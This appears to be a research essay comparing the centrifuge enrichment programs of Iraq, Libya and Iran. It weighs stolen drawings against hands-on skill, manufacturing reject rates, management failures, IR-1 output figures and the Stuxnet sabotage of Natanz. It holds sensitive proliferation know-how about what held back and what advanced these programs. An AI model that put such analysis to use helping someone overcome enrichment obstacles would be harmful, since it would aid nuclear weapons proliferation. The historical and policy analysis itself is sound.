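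Schaab (2001), in *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, recalls that explanations had to be repeated "over and over again". At the time he thought the Iraqis could not understand a simple technique, but he later came to believe they were afraid of making a mistake. Language may also have contributed, since Schaab could not follow the English that Stemmler spoke with them. The statement also serves as a defence by a convicted man, who insists that he thought he was helping Stemmler to set up a university laboratory.

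In September 1989 Schaab told Obeidi that he could not deliver everything on the proposed schedule. By Schaab's account, Obeidi was shaking and begged him to sign, saying that otherwise his superiors would "cut off my head". Hinze told Schaab privately that he need not keep to the dates, and Schaab signed, so Obeidi's superiors got a timetable that Schaab had already said he could not meet. This was bad management, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer treats management as central to explaining Iraq's slow progress.

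Obeidi's engineers were nevertheless getting better. Not long before, the program had been unable to tell that its own parts were out of balance. Now the engineers tested Schaab's early rotors on their own balancing machine and found that the balance was not good enough. They also calculated a stronger design, which Schaab checked and agreed was better.

In April 1990 Schaab spent three evenings helping the Iraqis assemble and test a rotor. They had turned down his and Stemmler's offer to build the main test stand and had built their own, using the design in the offer. Schaab thought it was poorly built, though they were obviously proud of it. The vacuum failed when the rotor had reached only half the desired speed. Someone then damaged the rotor by switching the machine off too abruptly. Schaab thought a missing pump might have caused the poor vacuum, so this failure too may have come partly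 from a lack of parts.

That was his last known visit to Iraq. Within a few months the rotor was running at its intended speed, and in July the group started a second test stand, this time with uranium hexafluoride. At the end of 1990, after poorer results in earlier months, one run reached a rate of 1.9 SWU a year. Iraq had expected about 2 from this design, and inspectors thought further tuning could have raised it to 2.7. A full day at 1.9 SWU a year produces only about 0.005 SWU. The engineers did not keep the enriched gas, but mixed it back with the waste to use again.

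Schaab knew of these later tests only from Iraq's declaration. But Iraq was trying to make the program look small, so it had little reason to invent a success. The Iraqis seem to have gone from a damaged rotor to a working centrifuge without Schaab present, although they stayed in touch with him and still used his rotors.

### Documents or skill?

Most of the obstacles had more than one cause, but it is usually possible to say what was mainly missing.

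| Obstacle | What was mainly missing | What got the program past it |
|---|---|---|
| High reject rate for Beams parts | Tools, along with skill in using them | Orders for parts from abroad |
| Undetected imbalance | A measuring tool | The balancing machine |
| Inefficient design | Withheld secrets | Stemmler's drawings |
| Vacuum fault at Rashdiya | Tacit knowledge | Stemmler's visit |
| Gaps in the drawings | Withheld or unwritten information | Mostly the Iraqis' own work |
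| Steel rotors outside specification | A precise enough machine, and experience | Nothing; the test machine used carbon fibre |
| No carbon-fibre rotors made in Iraq | Tools, along with training | Schaab's 38 rotors, for testing only |
| Nobody to turn designs into machining steps | Tacit knowledge | Schaab, in part |
| Impossible delivery dates | Good management | Nothing |
| Too little uranium gas for a plant | Good management, if Iraq's account is true | Nothing before the war |

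Tacit knowledge comes up several times in this history, and so do tools, but the largest single improvement came from stolen documents. The people involved disagreed about the value of experience. Stemmler had given the Iraqis written instructions for applying a protective coating to steel parts, which were enough for them to begin. But he said it "takes a long time to develop a feeling for the process", and he expected to spend many months in Iraq "making experiments together" with them.

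This closely fits the definition of tacit knowledge, but Stemmler had a reason to stress how hard the coating was to learn from documents, because the difficulty made Iraq need him more. He hoped for a professorship in Baghdad, and Hinze remembered an Iraqi official listing Stemmler's demands, which included a house on the Tigris, a butler and a car with a chauffeur. His claim was never properly tested on steel rotors, because the centrifuge that worked had a carbon-fibre rotor.

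The Iraqis told interviewers that Stemmler's most significant contribution was the drawings and documents. They also valued their conversations with him. One of their centrifuge experts said that Stemmler had forgotten many things and was not always accurate, but that even his wrong or incomplete answers helped them analyse their problems. The Iraqis may have preferred to credit the documents because this left more of the credit for themselves. Their assessment also covered only Stemmler, and they admired Schaab for his manual skill.

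Senior Iraqis also said that without their experience of the Beams machine, the new drawings "might have looked strange", which helps to reconcile these views. By August 1988 they had spent a year struggling with vibration, seals and rejected parts, and could see what the drawings were for. They needed some skill to use the documents, but they had gained it themselves by building a machine that never worked properly. A team without that year of experience would probably have got less from the same papers or depended more on Stemmler.

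The case therefore only partly supports the idea that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Experienced visitors solved problems quickly, as the theory predicts. But the program stayed stuck on steel rotors despite having an expert, and it moved on from its inefficient design largely because it obtained documents. Nobody knows how long the Iraqis would have taken with the documents alone.

### Planning for a high reject rate

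At a meeting in late 1988 the program's leaders had to decide whether to order equipment for a factory before they had a working prototype. Ordering early risked wasting money on the wrong machines if the design changed, but waiting would give Western intelligence agencies more time to discover the program and block its purchases. The leaders decided to order at once. By August 1990 Iraq was close to having all the machine tools it needed, whereas a more cautious program would have been much earlier in its buying when the embargo began.

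Secrecy and changing plans both slowed construction at Al Furat. Iraq told the German contractor for one building that it was a tube workshop, so Iraqi engineers had to specify rooms for centrifuges without revealing what the rooms were for. They also kept changing the plans as they learned more. According to Albright, they enlarged the test cascade from 36 machines to 120 in early 1990, which meant shrinking other rooms. The buildings were behind schedule when the war began.

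Iraq gave different figures for the factory's planned output in 1991 and 1996. In 1991 it declared 200 centrifuges a year, while inspectors expected 600 and thought 2,000 possible under certain circumstances. In 1996 Iraq said it had planned to make 1,000 a year from 1992 and 4,000 after an expansion in 1994 and 1995. The Federation of American Scientists gives estimates of between 2,000 and 5,000.

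A simple calculation shows why engineers who expected many rejects might have wanted such large numbers. Suppose a centrifuge has 100 parts, a single bad part ruins it, and faults occur independently. These assumptions are for illustration and don't come from Iraq's program. If each part has a probability *p* of being sound, the share of machines with no faults is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each part is sound | Share of machines without a fault | Machines to build for 1,000 good ones |
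|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | about 1,100 |
| 99% | 37% | about 2,700 |
| 98% | 13% | about 7,500 |
| 95% | 0.6% | about 169,000 |

Even a workshop that gets 95 percent of its parts right would produce fewer than one fault-free machine in a hundred. At that rate, a factory making 4,000 centrifuges a year would get about 24 good ones, compared with about 530 if 98 percent of its parts were right. Making more machines can therefore compensate for a moderate fault rate but not for a slightly higher one.

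Inspection greatly improves the result. If 95 percent of parts are sound and a test catches nine out of ten bad ones before assembly, about 99.5 percent of the parts that pass will be sound. The share of fault-free machines then rises from 0.6 to 59 percent, and the factory throws away fewer than one part in 20. The balancing machine mattered so much because a program can make up for many bad parts as long as it can tell which ones they are.

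Real factories differ from this example, mostly in ways that raise their yield. Faults tend to cluster because one worn tool spoils a whole batch of parts, which leaves more of the other centrifuges free of faults. Workers can also replace a bad part after a failed test. In his projections, Albright assumed that Iraq would reject 50 to 75 percent of its centrifuges, so a nominal output of 1,000 a year would yield 250 to 500 usable ones. In the 100-part example, those reject rates would mean that 98.6 to 99.3 percent of parts were sound. Iraq had not yet made enough centrifuges for anyone to know whether it could reach that level.

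### When a plant might have run

The embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 kept out the last of the factory equipment. It also stopped an automated machine that a Swiss company had built, with Schaab's help, for making carbon-fibre rotors. Iraq tried to bring the machine in through Singapore, but it got no further than Jordan, where investigators located it in November 1995, according to the IAEA. A training course for Iraqi staff, planned for autumn 1990, never took place. At the end of that year the engineers took their two test stands apart and hid them, before the bombing began in January 1991.

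At that point Iraq had never connected two centrifuges. The engineers had planned to run a pair together but were still improving the single machine. Iraq's leaders did not expect the country's own plants to produce enriched uranium as soon as they wanted it. In August 1990 they had ordered a crash program to build a bomb within six months, using the internationally inspected, highly enriched fuel from Iraq's research reactors.

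Estimates of when the centrifuges would have been ready differ by several years. Iraq officially planned to have its 1,000-machine plant running in 1994, but Obeidi told Albright that this was unlikely before 1997 or 1998. Assuming no war, Albright projected a 120-machine cascade in early 1993, about 1,000 more machines by 1996 and 2,500 in all by early 1997. FAS reports that a 100-machine cascade would have been operating by mid-1993. The first cascade would have been mainly for practice, since 120 machines would have made only about one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium a year.

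Albright doubted Obeidi's later date because the Iraqi experts had no documents to support it, and because so much foreign equipment and advice was arriving just before the war. The IAEA also judged that Iraq was close to success or well advanced in making and linking single-rotor centrifuges. Obeidi had an obvious interest in making the program look less threatening. But his estimate is not absurd, given that H+H had failed to deliver usable steel rotors, the carbon-fibre machine had never arrived and nearly every deadline had slipped. Most of the uncertainty comes from the fact that Iraq never tried to make hundreds of good centrifuges and keep them running together.

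## Libya, early 1980s to 2003: purchased centrifuges that never enriched uranium

Unlike Iraq, which had tried to build centrifuges, Libya tried to buy them. But it took about three years to successfully test even one of its 20 ready-assembled machines. In *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, Hart and Kile (2005) give a common explanation, arguing that the purchases brought Libya little closer to a bomb because its scientists and industry had a low absorptive capacity, meaning the ability to understand, adapt and use outside technology.

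This may well be true of the 20 assembled machines, which inspectors call L-1s because they were Libya's version of Pakistan's P-1. It is harder to apply to the L-2s, a more advanced model of which Libya next ordered 10,000. The suppliers never sent any rotating parts for them, and Libya gave up the program a year after the first large deliveries.

### How far to trust Libya's account

Ten days after renouncing the program on 19 December 2003, Libya gave the IAEA a four-page timeline of more than 20 years of secret work. Officials let inspectors go wherever they asked but could produce few documents about the early years, saying the paperwork had been lost in repeated reorganisations. The timeline left out a decade of contacts with Khan. According to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya filled the gap only after members of the Khan network had told inspectors a different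 story. Crail adds that the omissions did not suggest an attempt to keep a weapons capability.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) calls a Libyan statement "consistent" if it agrees with the inspectors' findings and everything else they know, and "not inconsistent" if they have too little information to confirm it but nothing credible contradicts it.

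The inspectors used the weaker phrase for Libya's account of its work in the 1980s and of a 1991 deal with Khan. They used the stronger one for its account of the large purchases that began in 2000, because they could check that account against the equipment, payment and shipping records, and interviews with the sellers. The history of what Libya bought is therefore more reliable than the history of what its engineers did in the early years.

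### A decade with a foreign expert

Libya's centrifuge work began in the early 1980s at the Tajura research centre near Tripoli, with help from a European expert. The expert had reportedly worked for a German firm, according to *Libya Nuclear Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. The IAEA's May 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, adds that the team experimented with two types of centrifuge. The expert also brought two mass spectrometers, which measure the proportions of different isotopes in a sample.

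When the expert left in 1992, Libya still had no operating centrifuge. Inspectors later found no trace of uranium on the surviving parts, which supports Libya's statement that the team never put uranium gas into them.

This phase should have gone better if personal contact were enough to pass on skill, since the Libyans worked with their adviser for about a decade, while Iraq's German helpers came only for visits. But the IAEA says only that the adviser had "relevant experience", so the adviser may have worked on one part of a centrifuge and known little about the rest. It is also unclear whether the team had good drawings or adequate machine tools.

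Working conditions were poor throughout the nuclear program. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, writes that Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and the government could not fire them because it had so few. Some equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other equipment in its packaging because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. At the Soviet-built research reactor, sand clogged the pipes because the Libyans could not filter the cooling water.

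Braut-Hegghammer traces these problems to the way Gaddafi weakened the state. Whatever their origin, only some of them were a lack of skill.

### Khan's first two offers

In January 1984 Khan met a senior Libyan official, explained what enrichment would require and offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology. Libya declined. The official later said the country did not have the people to set up such a program, and the IAEA records that he found the scientific and industrial demands too great.

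Libya made this admission of weakness more than 20 years later, when it had good reason to make its past program look small, so it may be less frank than it looks. Libya was already working on centrifuges with the European expert, so it had not rejected the technology. It may have thought Khan's version too ambitious or preferred the help it already had.

Talks resumed in late 1989 and led to an agreement. In January 1991 Libya received some L-1 design documents and components, but no complete machines. The next month it appointed a scientific committee to evaluate the drawings. Libyan officials told inspectors the information was not worth what they had paid. They also said the UN Security Council's 1992 embargo had kept them from carrying out the agreement. Much of the equipment they had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, and some of it went to Iran.

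The complaint about value could mean that Khan had held back important documents or that the committee could not use good ones. Libya has not published the committee's findings, so the episode is weak evidence for either explanation. According to Hart and Kile, the embargo covered arms and air travel, and the Council imposed it because Libya was not cooperating with investigations into the bombing of two airliners. The embargo probably made the 1991 deal harder to complete, but it cannot fully explain the deal's failure, because the Khan network delivered centrifuges in 1997 while it was still in force. A more determined buyer might have found a way round it.

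### Three years to one successful test

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive the program, and the Khan network began delivering L-1 centrifuges in June 1997. The 20 assembled machines were second-hand. According to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, Pakistan had retired them from its own program, and outside workshops made at least some of the parts for the other 200. Inspectors found that one casing had been in service in Pakistan until 1987.

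Libyan engineers set up a single centrifuge with one of the ready-made rotors and said they completed the first successful test by October 2000. They took more than three years to get a finished machine running, while Iraq's engineers went from drawings to a working centrifuge in about two.

The delay may have been longer. In May 2004 the IAEA reported two successful high-speed tests, both between May and December 2002. The dates would be consistent if the test in 2000 was at a lower speed. In that case, Libya needed about five years to run an L-1 centrifuge at high speed.

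A lack of hands-on skill probably explains part of the delay. Foreign experts trained Libyan staff in welding, gas handling, quality control and other general subjects, but Libya said nobody gave them practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges. They had written instructions at some point. A disc that Libya gave the inspectors contained a full set of L-1 drawings, with manuals for assembly and testing. Inspectors also found parts of crashed rotors, probably from failed tests.

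The IAEA does not say when the disc of manuals arrived. If the engineers already had it when they wrecked their rotors, their failure closely fits the definition of missing tacit knowledge. If it came after 2000, they had worked until then without manuals or a teacher.

The machines may also have been unusually difficult to work with. Lewis's *On Spinning Libyan Centrifuges* compares conflicting reports of Western tests done after Libya gave them up. The New York Times reported that the United States sent some L-1s to Britain, where experts "failed hopelessly" because the machines were too crude and temperamental. According to another report, Urenco tested sample parts in the Netherlands to check a Khan network member's claim that he had sabotaged them. Urenco's scientists concluded that the parts worked, though they might not last.

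The manager of the American plant that stored Libya's equipment said in 2005 that his side was "setting them up and operating them". The New York Times cited an anonymous expert who said Israel also got several P-1s running, and Computerworld's *Israel tested Stuxnet worm, says report* repeated the claim. Lewis thinks the British and Dutch stories might describe two separate tests or might be hopelessly muddled.

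If the British story is true, Libya's trouble with the L-1 doesn't show that its team was unusually incompetent, because people with access to one of the world's most experienced centrifuge industries had the same trouble. Tacit knowledge could still be part of the explanation, since the British may have lacked the feel for this model that Pakistani operators had gained from years of running it. The Israeli and American reports suggest that a capable team could eventually learn to run it.

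Libya may also not have been in a hurry. It had bought a plant for converting uranium ore into other compounds, but left most of the parts in storage from 1986 until 1998. Its new mass spectrometers did not arrive until late 1999 or early 2000. A shortage of uranium gas can't explain the delay, because a mechanical test needs none and Libya had owned a small amount since 1985. The most likely explanation is a combination of old machines, staff who had never been shown how to assemble them, and slack management. The published evidence is too thin to determine how much of the three-year delay each one caused.

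In late 2000 the engineers began to install three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. These needed 92 centrifuges in all, so the engineers would have had to assemble at least 72 from loose parts. That would have tested their skill much better than running one ready-made machine. But in April 2002, before the work was finished, Libya moved the equipment to another site for security reasons. The IAEA wrote in 2008 that none of the cascades was complete, but Hart and Kile report that the smallest was, as does NTI. Even a finished nine-machine cascade would have been only a training rig, with far too few stages to produce weapon-grade uranium.

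### Ten thousand centrifuges without rotors

Libya ordered the L-1's successor, the L-2, without waiting for the L-1 to work. It received two L-2s in September 2000, ordered 5,000 more, and later raised the order to 10,000. Hart and Kile describe the purchase as in effect a "turnkey" plant, with the Khan network supplying the parts and Libya doing only the final assembly. The IAEA confirmed in its August 2004 follow-up report that the network had arranged for foreign companies to make and ship the parts.

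Large deliveries, mainly of casings, began in December 2002. A year later the network had still not sent any rotating parts, so no team, however skilled, could have assembled an L-2 from what had arrived. The unopened crates that inspectors found in January 2004 are therefore weak evidence of whether Libya's engineers could have built the machines.

Nobody has established who was supposed to make the rotors. Hart and Kile mention a concern that an unidentified supplier had already made them, in which case Libya might have received them later. But the network may have been unable to make them, just as H+H had failed to make good steel rotors for Iraq. If so, the suppliers' lack of skill helped to stop Libya.

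Libya may have intended to make some parts itself. It bought a precision machine shop through the network in late 2001, and NTI reports that it also acquired a large stock of special steel and aluminium. Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir told investigators that a middleman had tried to obtain special tubes for the workshop from South Africa. The Washington Times (2004) reports that the middleman could not complete the deal, even though Libya had paid in advance.

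The IAEA's reports give a fairly detailed picture of what Libya had and what it still needed when it gave up the program.

| Part of the program | What Libya had in late 2003 | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 assembled machines, and parts for 200 more | Practical training in assembly and operation |
| L-2 centrifuges | Two test machines, and many parts for the 10,000 on order | All the rotating parts for the 10,000 |
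| Supporting equipment for the L-2 plant | Engineers who had studied a complete set in another African country | The equipment itself |
| Uranium gas | About 2 tonnes | The rest of the 20 tonnes it had discussed with the network |
| Plant to make more gas | Modules for the earlier chemical steps | The equipment for the last step |

The conversion plant had also come without assembly or operating instructions. Libyan staff still assembled most of it and tested it without uranium in early 2002, so they could sometimes manage without a manual. Most of the gaps in the table were missing goods. An experienced visitor could have helped with the L-1s, but Libya would still have lacked 10,000 rotors.

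Libyan officials said they had not received all the centrifuge parts they had ordered, and some of those parts may never have existed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* quotes a US State Department official who saw three possibilities: Khan's suppliers had cheated Libya, the parts had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them.

### The decision to give up

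In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys told British intelligence that Libya was willing to renounce its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. Libya kept buying centrifuge parts during the secret talks that followed. In October, Western governments intercepted a German-owned ship carrying some of these parts from Dubai. The search missed one container of L-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, after the program had ended and the United States had taken away the centrifuges.

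Hart and Kile describe a disagreement about why Gaddafi gave up the program. American officials credited the Iraq war and the seizure of the ship. Other observers saw the decision as part of a long effort to end Libya's isolation, since sanctions had badly damaged its economy. Libya's prime minister said that the weapons programs were using up scarce resources and would have had limited military or political value.

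Technical failure probably contributed to Libya's decision to give up the program. NTI lists slow and costly progress among the likely reasons, and a program close to success would have been harder to trade away. But Libya also had non-technical reasons to make a deal, and it stopped before its largest purchase could succeed or fail.

Libyan officials disagreed about how much they had given up. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* draws on Braut-Hegghammer's interviews with them in 2005 and 2006. Some said the program had not been much of one and that Libya had got a good deal. But Matuq, who had run the program in its last years, and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both thought Libya had been five years from being able to make a bomb.

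Braut-Hegghammer considers that estimate clearly unrealistic. Many officials felt cheated by the deal, which gave them a reason to exaggerate what they had surrendered, though they may have believed the estimate. Libya's engineers had reported only a few successful tests of single centrifuges. Even if the rotors had arrived, the engineers would have had to assemble thousands of centrifuges of a more advanced type and keep them running together.

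## Iran, 1987 to 2026: slow mastery of a weak design

Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings in 1987, the year Iraq started its program. Iraq had a machine running on uranium gas three years later. Iran needed twelve years to get that far, and another seven to enrich uranium in a full cascade. But it is the only one of the three countries that made thousands of centrifuges, and it later developed better machines than the one it had bought.

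For much of this long delay, hardly anyone in Iran was working on centrifuges, and in later years saboteurs were damaging the machines. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests for the view that drawings are of little use without skill.

### From the first drawings to the first cascade

Iran at first denied that it had ever had any drawings. In February 2003 it told inspectors that its engineers had started in 1997 and worked from published information, computer models and tests without uranium. The IAEA's experts concluded that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, from those sources alone. By October Iran had admitted that it got drawings around 1987 and had tested machines with uranium gas, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004).

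Most of the early dates in the table come from that report and from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2007). Most of the later ones come from *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021), a study for the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, and from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The IR-1 is Iran's version of the P-1.

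| Date | What Iran did or received |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Began searching the technical literature |
| 1987 | Bought P-1 drawings and, by its own account, some parts of two dismantled machines |
| 1988 | Began tests at a research centre in Tehran |
| 1994–1996 | Received a second set of P-1 drawings, parts for 500 machines, and drawings of the P-2 |
| 1999 | Fed uranium gas into a centrifuge for the first time |
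| 2002 | Ran up to 19 machines with uranium |
| Autumn 2003 | Had almost finished a 164-machine cascade, then shut it down |
| Spring 2006 | Completed a 164-machine cascade and enriched uranium in it |
| November 2007 | Had 18 such cascades, or 2,952 machines, and had fed gas into all of them |
| November 2009 | Had 8,692 machines installed in the main plant at Natanz |
| November 2013 | Had more than 18,000 IR-1s installed at its nuclear sites |

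The network had offered much more than Iran says it took in 1987. The IAEA (2006) describes a handwritten page on which a middleman offered a dismantled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Voûte and Lincy call the first P-1 designs incomplete. If they were, the first researchers lacked written information as well as skill.

The second supply was fuller but poor in quality. Dawn reported that the parts for 500 machines came from centrifuges that Pakistan had retired. They included bad bellows, the flexible joints between rotor sections, and the network had to send replacements in 1997. Iran says the sellers gave it the P-2 drawings in 1996 to make up for the poor P-1 parts, and key members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA.

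Iran says it never asked the sellers for technical help before 1993, then held 13 official meetings with them between 1994 and 1999. Successful tests came by the end of the decade. Personal contact may have helped, but so may the parts and documents the sellers brought and the staff Iran was adding by the end of the period. Iran also dealt with middlemen, who had been no help to the laser builders Collins studied.

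### Few people and long pauses

By Iran's account, only three researchers worked on the centrifuge from 1987 to 1993, or about 18 person-years. Iran also says the staff stayed small until 1997 and that a university joined the work in about 1998. The IAEA called the claim about 1987 to 1993 "not inconsistent" with its findings, the weaker of the two phrases it used. It found more support for Iran's account of the later 1990s, including the technical questions that Iranian staff had asked the network.

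Iran had the same reason as Libya to make its early work look small, but the low staffing is plausible. Officials said Iran left the P-2 drawings untouched until 2002 because of a shortage of professional staff and changes of management. That explanation would fit the political scientist Jacques Hymans's thesis that management largely determines how fast nuclear programs move.

The last pause was political. Iran announced a voluntary suspension of enrichment in October 2003 and shut down its nearly finished cascade the next month. It did not resume testing at Natanz until early 2006.

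The 19 years before the first full cascade divide into about six with three researchers, four with a small staff, six of serious work and a little over two of suspension. The six years of serious work are a fairer measure of how hard the machine was to master. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, quotes Kemp's estimate that Pakistan also took six years to complete its version of the design. Programs that developed simpler machines of their own took two years on average. The comparison between Iran and Pakistan is rough because the two six-year periods end at different stages, but it suggests that Iran was slow mainly because it started with a difficult machine and few people.

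### What the IR-1 delivered

Iran claims a nominal output of 2 to 3 SWU a year for the IR-1, but the average machine in the plant never reached 2. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, calculated the average from the amount of low-enriched uranium the plant produced and the number of machines being fed with gas.

| Period | SWU a year per machine | What was happening |
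|---|---|---|
| December 2007 to May 2008 | 0.43–0.47 | The first cascades were starting up |
| May to November 2008 | 0.69–0.80 | The first cascades had settled down |
| November 2008 to October 2009 | 0.49–0.64 | Iran was bringing a second group of cascades into use |
| November 2009 to August 2010 | 0.88–0.92 | Iran had taken many of the newer machines out of use |
| August 2010 to May 2011 | 0.75–0.99 | The newer cascades were coming back |
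| May to August 2011 | 0.74 | About 6,000 machines were running |

These figures are slightly too low because they leave out the partly enriched gas that operators dump when a machine shakes or breaks. Albright and Walrond estimate this loss at about a tenth of the total work.

Other estimates are similar. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) uses 0.8 SWU, based on production at Natanz before 2016. According to the Washington Institute, American officials used 0.9 to 1.0 when they assessed how quickly Iran could make material for a bomb, while Iran used 0.66. A low figure suited Iran because it made a given number of machines look less threatening.

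The IR-1 averaged 0.8 SWU, less than half of what Iran claimed. At that rate, Iraq's planned 1,500-machine plant would have needed 3,750 machines. Iraq's only working centrifuge reached 1.9 SWU, but that was the best run of a single machine tended by several engineers, while Iran's figure is an average over thousands of machines.

The plant also wasted gas. According to Iran's statements, ten kilograms of gas should have yielded about one kilogram of low-enriched product, but in the year to September 2011 it took 13 kilograms. Albright and Walrond suspect that much of the excess ended up in the dump tanks, which would mean that machines were failing often.

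Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 percent of the IR-1s failed each year. At that rate a 164-machine cascade loses a centrifuge about every three weeks, and only 59 percent of its original machines are left after five years. The plant's designers expected this and made broken machines quick to replace. Iran therefore had to keep making IR-1s just to replace the ones that failed. With 8,692 installed, a 10 percent failure rate would have required about 870 replacements a year.

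### Why the machines did badly

Poor imported parts help explain the trouble of the 1990s, but not much of what happened at Natanz. Iran told the IAEA that it had made the centrifuges in the first group of cascades itself. Albright and colleagues considered whether the Khan network had secretly supplied thousands more, but found no evidence that it had.

Dirt in assembly, which Aqazadeh blamed for the early rotors that turned to powder, was a mistake the engineers could correct once they had found it. (The "contamination" in IAEA reports on Iran is something else: traces of enriched uranium on equipment. Inspectors found highly enriched particles mainly on imported parts, which on balance supported Iran's statement that much of it had arrived with them.)

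The design is a better explanation for the lasting trouble. The P-1 is a supercritical machine, with a rotor made of several tubes joined by bellows. Albright and Walrond write that the Dutch centrifuge from which Khan's network derived it also broke too often, and Montgomery adds that Urenco had abandoned the design even before Khan stole it. The drawings also came without the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. An engineer who doesn't know why a dimension matters can't tell which errors are harmless, as Schaab had noticed when the Iraqis asked for needless accuracy.

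Output rose during 2008 but fell again in 2009 and 2011, and the newer cascades did worse than the older ones. If inexperience were the main problem, output should have kept improving as the operators learned. Albright and Walrond suggest that Iran may still not have mastered the manufacturing, though they also mention ageing machines and conclude that the data are too general to settle the matter.

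Some of the low output was deliberate. A government official who followed the program said in 2008 that Iran ran its centrifuges slightly below their intended speed so that fewer would break. As a rule of thumb, output grows with the square of the speed, so a machine running 5 percent slow loses about 10 percent of its output. Running slow therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall. The IAEA also found in 2007 that operators were feeding in less gas than it expected for a plant of this design. The operators may have been cautious, or unable to keep the cascades stable with more gas.

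Shortages also mattered, but less than outsiders expected. In 2011 experts close to the IAEA said that sanctions had left Iran short of the special steel for bellows, and Albright and Walrond thought it unlikely that Iran would ever build tens of thousands of IR-1s. Two years later Iran had more than 18,000 installed, so the shortage had either eased or been less severe than it looked.

### Stuxnet

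Sabotage makes this harder to interpret, because a sabotaged machine looks much like a badly made one. President George W. Bush reportedly authorised covert operations against the program in 2008, according to La Radioactivité's *Technical Challenges*. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with imported power equipment at the Natanz pilot plant.

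The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers found in 2010. Its creators designed it to take over the equipment that controls motor speed and run the motors too fast for a short time and, about a month later, too slow, while switching off the warnings that would have alerted the operators. The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so someone, perhaps an unwitting employee, must have carried the worm in on a portable drive.

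Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1s in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. Most of the visible trouble was in the second group of 18 cascades. Twelve of these were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By early 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18.

The evidence that Stuxnet did this is circumstantial. The speeds written into its code closely match the IR-1's. The timing also fits a statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites more than a year before November 2010. Salehi said Iran had caught it before it did any harm. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". But nobody outside Iran, including the IAEA, could confirm that Natanz used the particular devices that the worm targeted.

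The failures could also have come from a batch of badly made machines. Albright and colleagues think this less likely, because Iran would have had to build its second group of cascades worse than its first and the machines took so long to break. They call their assessment preliminary.

Estimates of the delay depend on what the analyst counts. There was hardly any delay in the production of low-enriched uranium, which rose during the months when the machines were breaking. In the spring of 2009 Iran had about 5,000 machines enriching at roughly 0.5 SWU a year each, for a total of 2,500 SWU a year. In early 2010 it had just under 4,000 machines at about 0.9 SWU each, for a total of about 3,500. Albright and Walrond suggest that the average rose because the machines still running had always been the better ones.

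The setback looks larger when measured by the number of centrifuges enriching uranium. That number did not pass its 2009 level until late 2010 or early 2011, so growth stopped for about a year and a half. Ordinary breakdowns may have caused some of that delay. Nobody knows how well the newer cascades would have run without the worm, so any estimate of what Iran would have produced is partly a guess.

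A thousand IR-1s is also not much more than Iran might have lost in a normal year, although these failed within a few months. Iran was able to replace them, which suggests that by 2010 it could make the IR-1 in quantity, even if the machine was poor. Stuxnet may have done harm at other times too. The security company Symantec reported in 2013 that an earlier version, aimed at the cascades' valves, was in circulation by November 2007, so sabotage could partly explain the poor results of 2008. The later version may have shortened the lives of the machines that survived and contributed to the decline of 2011. But the worm can't fully explain why the IR-1 has a bad reputation, because the Dutch machine it was based on had also been unreliable.

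### Machines of Iran's own

Iran began work on a replacement in 2002, when its atomic energy organisation hired a private company in Tehran to develop the P-2. The company's owner decided that Iran could not make the steel rotor with bellows in the drawings, so he chose a shorter, subcritical machine with a single carbon-fibre rotor. He made seven rotors in little more than a year. The Institute for Science and International Security (2008) estimated that the later IR-2, built on the same idea, could match the P-2's output because its lighter rotor could spin faster.

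In 2004 the IAEA was suspicious of how quickly the contractor had modified the P-2 drawings, which he had supposedly first seen in early 2002. Inspectors wondered whether someone had been working on the P-2 secretly since the mid-1990s. By 2007 they had found no credible sign that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts in those years, and they judged its account of the declared work consistent with their findings. The simplest explanation for his speed is that years of trouble with the P-1 had taught Iranian engineers which parts of a design to avoid.

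That would be a more useful skill than following a drawing. Iraq's engineers had gained something similar from the Beams machine, but the war came before they could use it on a design of their own.

Voûte and Lincy use IAEA reports, photographs and Iranian statements to trace what followed. Iran began testing the single-rotor machines in early 2008 but never took them beyond small cascades. It soon moved on to the two-rotor IR-2m and IR-4 and went back to joining the rotors with a bellows, which the contractor had avoided a few years earlier.

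| Machine | First tests at Natanz | First cascade of about 164 machines | First use in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | Early 2009 | October 2011 | November 2020 |
| IR-4 | Early 2009 | November 2013 | By May 2021 |
| IR-6 | By early 2013 | By August 2021 | April 2021, in a smaller or similar cascade |

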